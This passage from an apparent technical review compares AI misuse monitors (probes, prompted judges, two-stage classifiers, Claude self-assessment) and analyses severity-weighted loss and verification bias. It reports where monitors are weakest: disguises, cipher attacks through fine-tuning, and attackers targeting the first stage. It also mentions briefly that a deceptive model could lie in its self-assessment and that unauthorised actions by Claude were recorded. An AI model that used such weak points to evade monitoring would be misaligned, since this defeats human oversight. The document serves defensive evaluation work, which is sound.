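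*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) addressed some of these objections with a new benchmark of 33 systems. On direct requests, the best specialised filters now matched the best general models. Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the benign ones. General models still did better on jailbreaks, with higher median detection on three of four datasets. The benchmark also included harmless requests in disguise, and the median false-positive rate on these was 50.4% for specialised filters and 14.2% for general models. Many of the filters had apparently learned to detect the disguise. Lakera Guard, for example, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the disguised harmless requests.

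Two specialised filters beat every general model on prompt injections, although the researchers asked the general models to look for harm, not injections. Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, had a lower false-positive rate than GPT-5.2 but caught fewer jailbreaks (86.4% compared with 90.5%).

An attacker cares less about these averages than about a monitor's weakest point. For one of the 13 disguises in the new benchmark, the median system caught only 11.6% of harmful requests. The median was 10.1% for general models and 43.1% for specialised filters, so replacing a cheap filter with an expensive judge could make this attack easier. Neither version of BELLS includes attackers who adapt to the monitor, so the results show how well monitors handle known disguises, but not how long they would withstand an attacker searching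 for weaknesses.

### Enciphered text

Probes can outperform prompted language models when the guarded model understands disguised text better than an outside reader does. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra and colleagues, 2025) studies services that let customers train their own version of a model. A customer can teach the model a cipher, then exchange harmful questions and answers with it that a monitor can't easily read.

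Youstra and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on seven ciphers and on several ordinary tasks. They then trained one linear probe on activations from many of these versions, leaving out three of the ciphers. They compared the probe with a prompted Claude Sonnet model and with each Llama version prompted to check its own input. The prompts warned about ciphers and gave examples. The table shows the percentage of enciphered harmful requests that each monitor caught.

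| Type of cipher | Probe | Claude Sonnet | Customised model itself |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looks like ordinary text, in the probe's training | 100 | 45.8 | 87.4 |
| Looks like ordinary text, new to the probe | 99.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 |
| Visibly enciphered, in the probe's training (three ciphers) | 100 | 100 | 99.7–99.9 |
| Visibly enciphered, new to the probe (two ciphers) | 96.8–99.5 | 100 | 99.7 |

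The probe clearly outperformed Claude only on the two ciphers that look like ordinary text. Claude could catch visibly enciphered text without understanding it, because it was instructed to reject encrypted messages. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which had no such instructions, caught almost nothing in any of the seven ciphers.

The probe did poorly on ciphers when it was trained only on plain text, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it dramatically. Youstra and colleagues conclude that the probe learned to recognise harm regardless of its form. But they didn't test harmless messages in the ciphers used for harmful ones, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the use of a cipher, much as the injection probes learned to recognise a position in the conversation. Attackers can also search for inputs that get past a probe, and Youstra and colleagues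 didn't test theirs against anyone trying to do so.

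## High-stakes inputs

A miss rate counts every missed conversation equally, whether the user asked for a phishing email or for help with a pathogen. Any developer would rather miss the request for the phishing email. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety evaluation measures both how severe the harm would be and whether a model's response makes it more likely.

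People who worry about cheap monitors in high-stakes settings could mean that the monitors miss severe cases more often than mild ones, or that missed severe cases cause most of the harm. Even if a monitor is most accurate on severe cases, the few it misses can still cause most of the harm.

### Severity-weighted loss

Severity-weighted loss adds up the harm from the cases a monitor misses. Let cᵢ be the cost of missing harmful case i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor catches it. The loss is

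L = Σ cᵢmᵢ

If every case costs 1, this is just the number of misses. Dividing by the number of harmful cases gives the average loss, which has two parts:

average loss = average cost × miss rate + Cov(c, m)

The last term is the covariance between how harmful a case is and whether the monitor misses it. It is positive if the monitor tends to miss the more harmful cases and negative if it tends to catch them. Severe cases can cause most of the harm whichever sign the covariance has, because their share also depends on how much more harmful they are than other cases.

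The weighted error in the Gemini study gave misses and false alarms different weights, but it gave every miss the same weight. Costs that vary with severity also change where the threshold should be. Suppose a false alarm costs f, and a conversation has probability p of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of pc, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)f, so flagging is cheaper when

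p > f / (f + c)

If missing a mild case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag mild cases at probabilities above 9%. If missing a severe case is 1,000 times as bad, it should flag severe cases at probabilities above 0.1%. A single threshold for every kind of harm will be too low for mild cases, too high for severe ones, or both. Using separate thresholds requires a monitor that can distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, which is difficult for a small classifier.

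### Claude's ratings of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, offers the most direct evidence on whether monitors are more likely to miss severe cases. It describes a cheap monitor in which Claude rates its own conversations. After Claude responds to the user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, the conversation's priority for human review and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The user never sees this exchange, and later turns of the conversation don't include it.

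The method needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in its KV cache and reuses them, so Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a short answer. A Chinese news article on the study, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), puts the coded part of the answer at about ten tokens and the extra computation at under 2% on live traffic. The Haiku filter that Cunningham and colleagues evaluated in 2025 added about 25%.

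The short instruction leaves out the detailed policy, so Claude has to learn it in training. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments. Claude first learned to reproduce these. The researchers computed the training loss only on the assessment, so Claude didn't also learn to imitate the harmful requests that came before it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a valid format, the right verdict, the right harm category and subcategory, a correct report of whether Claude had refused, and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

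In the main test, the judge was a stronger model prompted to classify the same conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the judge flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one in ten of the judge's flags were high-priority, Claude would have missed about 24% of the others, compared with 6% of the high-priority ones. This suggests that cheap monitors don't do worst on severe cases.

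The monitor also detected kinds of harm missing from its training. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on the missing category barely fell, and Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud. This matters for severe harms because developers often have few real examples of them.

### Limits of the self-assessment result

These results come from one company's system, and they depend heavily on the model. 凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught only about 16% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the largest caught 96%. A probe or a small distilled classifier might not share Fable 5's strength on severe cases. That strength may also come partly from training, which rewarded Claude for matching the teacher's priority scores. A monitor trained only on verdicts or probabilities of harm doesn't learn which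 cases matter most.

A judge might give a conversation high priority for human review because the harm is urgent or because the violation is obvious, so priority isn't quite the same as severity. Obvious violations are easy for Claude to flag too, so some of the difference between 94% and 78% could come from how clear the cases were. The judge also decides which conversations belong in the high-priority group. If it overlooks a severe case or rates it as minor, Claude can miss that case without lowering the 94%.

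A model that rates its own conversations may also be too lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that language models judge an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it than when the same action is attributed neutrally. This bias should matter less when Claude assesses a user's request than when it assesses its own actions as an agent. 凤凰网 says the system has recorded unauthorised actions by Claude, so it can catch some of them. But a model that deliberately deceived its users could also lie in its assessment.

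Attackers can also get past self-assessment. When the researchers tested it as a live filter that blocked attacks, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Because blocking shows attackers which wording to change, Anthropic runs the assessments in the background, groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

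Grouping flags by account makes individual misses less important. Suppose reviewers examine any account with at least three flags in a day. If the monitor catches 78% of harmful conversations and its misses are independent, an account with five harmful conversations that day will reach three flags 93% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, an account with 20 harmless conversations will reach three flags only about 0.1% of the time. In practice, misses within an account are probably correlated.

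A nightly check works for harms that build up through repetition. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and a group that was using Claude to automate romance-and-investment scams. The check works much less well when one answer is enough to cause a disaster, because the user already has the answer by the time it runs.

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. This is also a reason not to assume that cheap monitors are generally good at detecting severe cases. A monitor trained to detect one kind of harm may miss nearly every case of another, however severe.

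### How a few misses can cause most of the harm

Even if severe cases are the ones a monitor catches best, they can still account for most of its severity-weighted loss. Take 1,000 conversations that a judge flags, and assume that 100 of them are severe and that missing a severe case costs 100 times as much as missing any other. Both assumptions are for illustration and don't come from Anthropic's study. With the study's recall figures, the losses are:

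| | Cases | Missed | Cost of each miss | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe | 100 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Other | 900 | 214 | 1 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | | 814 |

Only 6 of the 220 misses are severe, but they carry about 74% of the loss.

The monitor's strength on severe cases still makes a large difference. If it missed 22% of severe and other cases alike, it would miss 22 severe cases and 198 others, allowing 2,398 units of harm. The actual harm is about a third of that. Weighted by harm instead of by number of cases, the monitor's recall is 92.5%, because it prevents 10,086 of the 10,900 units that would occur without it.

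The 74% figure depends on both assumptions. The next table shows how the share of the loss from severe cases changes as the assumptions change, with recall held at 94% for severe cases and 78% overall.

| Severe share of flagged cases | Severe costs 10 times as much | Severe costs 100 times as much | Severe costs 1,000 times as much |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| 10% | 22% | 74% | 97% |
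| 30% | 47% | 90% | 99% |

When a tenth of the cases are severe, a severe miss has to be about 36 times as bad as another miss before severe cases account for half the loss. That ratio seems easy to reach if the severe case is a mass-casualty weapon and the other is a spam email, but it might be too high for a monitor that screens only for different degrees of insulting language.

Severity-weighted loss is also hard to measure because a few cases account for so much of it. If a test contains 100 severe cases and the monitor misses 6, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, which puts the severe part of the loss between about 200 and 1,300. One more severe miss would offset catching 100 more of the other cases. A random sample of flagged conversations would contain few severe ones, so a developer who wants a reliable estimate needs to sample severe cases more heavily.

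The losses assigned to errors are guesses, and treating all severe cases as equally harmful hides differences between them. If one of the six missed cases carried a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the total loss would rise from 814 to 10,714, and that case would account for 93% of it. Developers can avoid putting a number on each harm by reporting recall separately for each level of severity. They still need rough estimates of harm to decide how many extra false alarms they would accept to catch one more severe case.

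### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to directly detect high-stakes interactions, which they define as those whose context indicates that a language model's actions or answers could have substantial real-world consequences. For example, asking a chatbot for medical or investment advice can be high-stakes even when the user has no bad intentions.

The researchers trained the probes entirely on synthetic examples. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words, so they had it write pairs of situations that shared a subject and the people involved. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is that a teacher and her students discover a chemical plant discharging untreated waste into the sea, and the low-stakes situation is that a teacher's class loses interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote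 a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as it could. The researchers varied tone, length, style and language across pairs.

The researchers dropped messages whose stakes GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10, or rated with confidence below 8. They also used a word-counting classifier to remove examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial". This left about 8,000 messages.

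The researchers tested on six existing datasets, which included chatbot conversations, medical records, statements about mental health, and requests to AI agents with access to tools. Most of the text came from real people. GPT-4o labelled these examples too, with the same exclusions, and the researchers balanced each dataset so that half the examples were high-stakes.

The probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had an average AUROC of 0.916 on this unfamiliar data, compared with 0.929 for Llama itself when prompted to do the same job. The probe beat all the models with 1 billion parameters and was about as good as those with 8 to 12 billion. It also did much better than a simple classifier based on word frequencies, so it had learned more than a list of alarming words. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored slightly higher than the prompted model (0.887 vs. 0.877).

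More expensive monitors didn't always do better. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.960 after writing out its reasoning, while Llama 3.3 70B had 0.970 without doing so. These scores aren't directly comparable to the probe's 0.916, because the same prompted Llama models scored higher here than in the probe's comparison. Since GPT-4o supplied the labels, some of Sonnet's apparent errors may just reflect a different standard for what counts as high-stakes.

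These averages look better than the probe's recall, which was 43% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe also tended to score the stakes lower than GPT-4o did. A developer could correct a consistent underestimate by lowering the threshold, but that wouldn't help on the mental health dataset, where the probe also ranked cases poorly. Nearly every language model beat the probe there, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why.

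Further training on a few examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance. The researchers set aside part of four of the datasets for this training. With 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, the average AUROC rose noticeably, and with more examples the probe outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Starting from the synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available. The researchers didn't give their fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so it isn't clear whether probes benefit more than other monitors.

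Finding the 32 examples may be harder than labelling them. If 1% of a developer's traffic is high-stakes, the developer would need to sample about 1,600 conversations at random to find 16 high-stakes ones.

### Detecting high stakes and being accurate when stakes are high

Detecting high stakes is different from detecting misuse. A nurse who asks about a child's morphine dose is in a high-stakes conversation but isn't misusing the model, while a request for a fake café review is misuse with low stakes. The 43% recall means that this probe, at a strict threshold, missed 57% of the conversations that GPT-4o labelled high-stakes, not that probes miss 57% of severe misuse.

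To find out whether a misuse monitor is less accurate when stakes are high, a developer needs each conversation labeled for whether it breaks the policy and how much harm could follow. The developer can then compare the monitor's recall on severe and mild violations, as Anthropic's study did with priority scores. The developer also needs to compare false-positive rates at high and low stakes. A monitor that treats high stakes as a sign of misuse might catch every severe violation but also wrongly flag legitimate conversations, such as the nurse's.

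A stakes probe could still help a misuse monitor by estimating c, the harm a miss would cause, so that the system could use a lower threshold when c is higher. The probe would have to be accurate on the severe cases themselves, but it tends to underestimate stakes, which would set the thresholds for those cases too high.

### Blatant and subtle cases

Severe violations may be easy to catch when they are blatant. A direct request for a nerve agent uses distinctive vocabulary, breaks a rule that every policy includes, and resembles examples that developers collect on purpose. The judge is likely to be confident about such a request, so the monitor gets a clear label to learn from. Mild violations are often closer to the line between permitted and forbidden content, where people also disagree.

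Subtle severe cases have few of these advantages. McKenzie and colleagues wrote their own difficult prompts to see what their probe would misclassify. Its score for high-stakes content sometimes fell when a prompt used humour, placed a dangerous request next to an ordinary one, or described a crime in the language of ethics. The probe also wrongly classified a message about a customer who had collected a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It evidently still relied on surface cues to some extent, despite the effort to remove them from the training data.

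People seeking help with the worst harms have the most reason to disguise what they want. They may spread a project over several conversations, none of which looks severe on its own. An expert may ask a short technical question whose importance only another expert would recognise. Severe cases like these are harder to detect, so a monitor could miss severe cases more often than mild ones, even if it catches nearly all the blatant ones.

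A judge's labels can hide this. Suppose that 80 of 100 severe cases are blatant and 20 are subtle. The judge rates all the blatant cases high-priority, but only 5 of the subtle ones. If the monitor catches 78 of the blatant cases and 2 of those 5, its recall on high-priority cases is 80 out of 85, or 94%. If it also misses the 15 subtle cases that the judge didn't recognise, its recall on all severe cases is only 80%. These numbers are invented, but a monitor with a figure like Anthropic's could likewise miss most of the subtle cases.

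Stronger models should help detect subtle misuse. Mariaccia and colleagues suggest using them for this purpose and regard misuse detection as a capability in its own right. The rise in recall from 16% to 96% across Anthropic's four model sizes is consistent with that view. But a monitor also inherits its judge's errors. To measure recall on severe cases that the judge misses, developers can ask specialists to disguise requests they already know to be dangerous, so that the labels don't depend on the judge.

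## Two-stage systems and the cases the judge never sees

A developer can combine a cheap monitor with a more expensive one in a two-stage system. The cheap monitor screens every conversation and passes the ones it flags to the second stage, which may be the expensive judge itself or a larger classifier trained to match it. Flagging 5% of harmless conversations would be intolerable if the first stage blocked them, but here it only creates extra work for the second stage. The second stage can't correct the first stage's misses, however, because it never receives those conversations.

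### Which cases to pass on

The threshold design, which Anthropic's systems use, sends every case that scores above a threshold to the second stage and treats the rest as harmless. The uncertain-middle design has two thresholds. It lets through cases below the lower one, flags cases above the higher one without a second check, and sends those in between to the judge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses this design.

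Skipping the judge for obvious violations saves very little when violations are rare. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, it saves at most 0.1% of the cost of judging everything, plus the cost of judging false alarms the monitor was confident about, which then go uncorrected.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies the uncertain-middle design within a single probe. The probe first computes an ordinary linear score. If the score is close to 0 or 1, it stops. Otherwise it adds terms that multiply activations together, which can detect combinations a linear probe misses. On a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, this performed about as well as computing every term for every prompt, with little more computation than the linear probe alone. The extra terms use the same activations, averaged over the whole prompt, so they probably wouldn't help detect a short attack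 in a long document.

### What two stages cost

If the first stage costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of cases, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) put a probe's compute at 0.1% of the guarded model's, purely for illustration, and that of a classifier as large as the guarded model at 100%. If the probe passes 5% of traffic to the classifier, the two together use 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or 5.1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on all traffic. The researchers measured the fraction passed on, f, using only harmless examples, because harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic.

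The second stage accounts for nearly all of that 5.1%, so making the probe cheaper would save almost nothing. The first stage accounts for a larger share when it is a language model. In one system from Cunningham and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage cost about a third as much per case as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

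A first stage saves money only if the share of cases it settles, 1 − f, is larger than c₁/c₂. A probe easily passes this test. With three stages, the test can be misleading. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example with stages that cost 1, 2 and 100. The cheapest stage fails the test because it settles only 10% of cases and costs half as much as the next one. Yet removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the middle stage would send those same cases to the most expensive one.

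The formula also assumes that the cases passed on are of average length. Long conversations cost more to judge, and a probe that takes the highest score anywhere in a conversation flags them more often, so 5% of conversations could easily contain 10% of the text.

### Recall across two stages

In the threshold design, a case counts as harmful only if both stages flag it. The system's recall is therefore

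R = R₁ × R₂

where R₁ is the first stage's recall and R₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful cases it receives. If these are 95% and 90%, the system catches 85.5% of harmful cases. Even a perfect judge could raise this only to 95%. False-positive rates multiply in the same way, so if the first stage flags 5% of harmless cases and the second flags 2% of the harmless cases it receives, the system flags 0.1%.

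R₂ can differ from the judge's recall on all traffic. Suppose the judge would catch 90% of harmful cases if it examined everything. If the two stages' misses are independent, the system catches 85.5%. If the judge would also have missed every harmful case the first stage misses, the system still catches 90%.

Overlapping false alarms hurt a two-stage system because a harmless case that both stages misjudge gets flagged. The ideal monitor to pair with a judge would miss the same harmful cases as the judge but raise false alarms on different harmless ones. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, warns that two models from the same family that differ only in their prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. A second model that repeats all of the first one's errors adds nothing. The review recommends a second stage that comes from another provider or uses a different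 kind of evidence.

### How two stages can beat the judge alone

Because the first stage removes many of the false alarms the judge would raise, the developer can set a lower threshold for the judge. Suppose the judge alone catches 90% of harmful cases with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 95% with a rate of 0.5% at a lower threshold. The developer chooses the lower threshold and adds a first stage that passes on 99% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the system catches about 94% of harmful cases and wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless ones, which is better on both counts than the judge alone at the higher threshold. If the first stage passes on every harmless case that the judge would wrongly flag, the false-positive rate stays at 0.5%.

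In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested two-stage systems in which the second stage was always a fully trained classifier as large as the guarded model. The best first stages were the probe with a running average and a classifier made by retraining only the guarded model's last layer. Either one cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. At some settings the two stages did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which the researchers attribute to uncorrelated errors. But when the first stage passed on too few cases, the system could do worse than the first stage alone, because it treated every case the first stage didn't pass on as harmless.

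The attacks in this test came from people trying to defeat other classifiers. An attacker who knows about the first stage can target it, and it may be easier to fool than the second. The researchers warn that even a small weakness in the first stage on ordinary data could give an attacker a significant advantage.

The Gemini researchers combined their selected probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The researchers also report that sending about 8% of prompts to Flash beat either method alone. If all prompts cost the same, 8% would be about a twelfth of Flash's cost, so the one-fiftieth figure presumably comes from a setting that sent Flash fewer or shorter prompts. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost,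 even though the researchers left out the cost of its reasoning. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

McKenzie and colleagues sent a language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. For most of the language models they tried, the combination had a higher AUROC than either one alone. When a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B examined only 40% of cases, the pair did as well as that model alone did on all of them. Even a model that was worse than the probe could improve on the probe's results, although a prompted Gemma 3 1B made them much worse. Adding the probe did not raise the peak performance of Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest model, but the pair achieved similar results with a fraction of the compute.

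The researchers don't recommend sending the middle cases to the judge in a real system, where flagged cases would normally go on for further checks. The method also depends on how common high-stakes cases are. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median score fell where the probe was least sure. If only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the judge would mostly review ordinary conversations, such as requests for recipes or homework help.

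They suggest that a probe could serve as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, where its recall is much higher than the 43% it achieves at 1%. By the cost formula, this would cost 20–40% as much as judging everything.

Gains in accuracy are also small or absent when cheap and expensive models make the same mistakes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's rubric-grading study, two-stage systems matched the best language-model judge on seven collections of graded work at between 5.6% and 46.8% of its cost. On one collection, a two-stage system beat the best judge in its comparison group by 3.7 percentage points, but only because that judge was weak there, and another Gemini model alone did better than the system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models of this kind, reports a gain of at most 2.7 points even with ideal thresholds. In one of its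 tests, the cheap model was so unreliable that the system sent 92–100% of cases to the expensive one.

### Passing on cases that the judge can improve

An uncertain score shows that the first stage might be wrong, but not whether the judge would do better. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how relying on uncertainty can fail. In the first, a doctor asked about a wrist scan. The probe correctly scored the message as low-stakes, but the score was close enough to the median that the method of McKenzie and colleagues called the judge, which was confidently wrong. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confidently wrong, so the message never reached the judge, which would have been right.

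Their alternative is to estimate the value of calling the judge:

v = P_judge(y) − P_probe(y)

where y is the correct label and each P is the probability given to it. For the car, v is about +1, and for the wrist scan it is −0.95. Nobody knows the correct label when a new message arrives, so the researchers trained a second probe to predict v from the activations. The system calls the judge when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

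With Gemma 3 27B as the judge and at most 35% of cases passed to it, this approach raised AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over the method of McKenzie and colleagues. It can also pass on fewer cases than the limit allows when further calls wouldn't help. The researchers chose the threshold on separate data so that, with 90% confidence, the share of cases passed on would stay within the limit. That guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles the separate data. The tests used the balanced datasets of McKenzie and colleagues. The second probe also needs correct labels to learn from, including labels for cases on which the first probe was confidently wrong, which a developer who has judged only uncertain cases won't have.

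### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed account of a two-stage monitor in use. Anthropic's earlier defence had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's answer. Attackers got past it by scattering parts of a request through harmless material, or by having Claude disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

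The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt as Claude writes. It used 50% more compute than the earlier defence. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it and updated the underlying models, which cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage model accounts for a factor of 3, and everything else, including the two-stage design, accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

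In the final system, a linear probe on Claude's own activations replaced the small classifier. The researchers developed this probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using soft labels from a larger classifier that they had fine-tuned from the same model. Each label covers a whole exchange, whereas the probe has to give a score at every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. To prevent this, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and gave the loss at each position t a weight of

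wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged raw score at that position and the sum runs over all positions s. A position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. A harmless opening with a low score therefore hardly affects training, while a confident flag anywhere in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

Roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging two separate language-model classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each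 other. The researchers picked the weights that worked best on the test data, but equal weights did about as well.

The final system therefore keeps the probe's score when it calls the Haiku classifier:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system refuses when z is above 0. If the probe gives 3 and the second-stage classifier gives −1, z is 1.2 and the system refuses, even though the classifier alone would have let the exchange through. The classifier can overrule the probe only with a more strongly negative score, such as −5, which brings z to −0.6 and lets the exchange go ahead.

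The researchers ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in every 110 exchanges the probe sent on. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the computation.

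The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Much of that improvement came before the two-stage design, since the researchers' own version of the earlier defence had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The two-stage system without a probe had a rate of 0.036%.

### Four systems under attack

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to make each system answer eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table gives costs relative to the earlier defence.

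| | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative cost | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier defence | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

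The cheapest system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If its true rate were the same as that of the two classifiers in sequence, testers would still find at most one about 48% of the time. If it were the same as the earlier defence's, they would do so about 12% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, so the uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest.

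The tests also used different guarded models, though the researchers argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For both two-stage systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably produced better attacks. But testers no longer had to spend credits on each query, which may have encouraged them to send more queries per idea and so lowered the rate per query. The classifiers also improved between tests, so a better second stage could have hidden a loss caused by adding the first.

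Time to success doesn't settle the question. The tester who found the one vulnerability in the final system estimated that it took 30 hours, while the five in the two-classifier system took 33 hours on average. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found attacks on that system that worked across questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The results are good evidence that a two-stage system can cost far less without an obvious loss of security, but weak evidence that the final system is more secure than the ones before it.

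### Verification bias

The December trial measured how often the system would refuse, but not its recall. Measuring recall would require judging some of the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe let through. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. It arises when a test's result affects which patients get the more reliable examination that could show the test was wrong. Doctors rarely order a biopsy after a normal scan, so they seldom find the cancers that scans miss.

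Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, the judge sees only the conversations the first stage flags, and the judge is always right. The table shows what happens when the developer raises the first stage's threshold.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| **The judge examines** | | |
| Harmful | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| **The judge never examines** | | |
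| Harmful | 200 | 600 |
| Harmless | 949,050 | 994,005 |
| **Recall in the judge's records** | 100% | 100% |
| **True recall** | 80% | 40% |

The judge's records contain only the cases in the top half. At either threshold, the monitor flagged every harmful case in those records, so its apparent recall is 100%. Raising the threshold triples the number of harmful conversations the monitor misses, but the change looks like a success in the records because the queue shrinks by almost 90% and the share of flags that are correct rises from 1.6% to 7.4%.

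The measured share of flags that are correct is still accurate. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this kind of figure stays unbiased when the test result alone decides which patients get the reliable examination, but not when other information about the patient also affects the choice. A developer who runs the judge on every flagged conversation can therefore trust the measured share of false alarms among them, but not a recall or false-positive rate calculated from the same records.

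Checking a few unflagged cases doesn't remove the bias if the developer pools them with the flagged ones. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal results, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal results, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among the people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But the 75 biopsies represent 100 people and the 40 represent 400, and weighting them accordingly lowers the estimate to 57%.

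Using a weaker judge for unflagged cases causes a different bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, giving patients with positive results a better reference test than those with negative results makes a test look better at both finding disease and ruling it out. A developer who has a frontier model check the flagged cases and a small model check the rest could introduce the same bias, especially if the small model tends to miss the same cases as the monitor.

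Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias in their published studies. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

In the uncertain-middle design, the judge doesn't examine confident flags either, so its records leave out the monitor's most confident false alarms as well as its most confident misses. Complaints from wrongly blocked users may reveal some of the false alarms, but users who get help with something harmful won't report the misses.

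The bias can also carry over into training. If a developer retrains the monitor on the judge's latest verdicts, the new examples include many false alarms but none of the harmful conversations the first stage missed. The retrained monitor may get better at recognising harmless look-alikes without learning anything about the attacks it misses, and only the improvement will appear in the judge's records.

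## Choosing which cases the judge should label

The judge can examine only a small fraction of the conversations that a monitor doesn't flag, so the developer needs a sample that reveals as much as possible about the monitor's recall and where to set its threshold.

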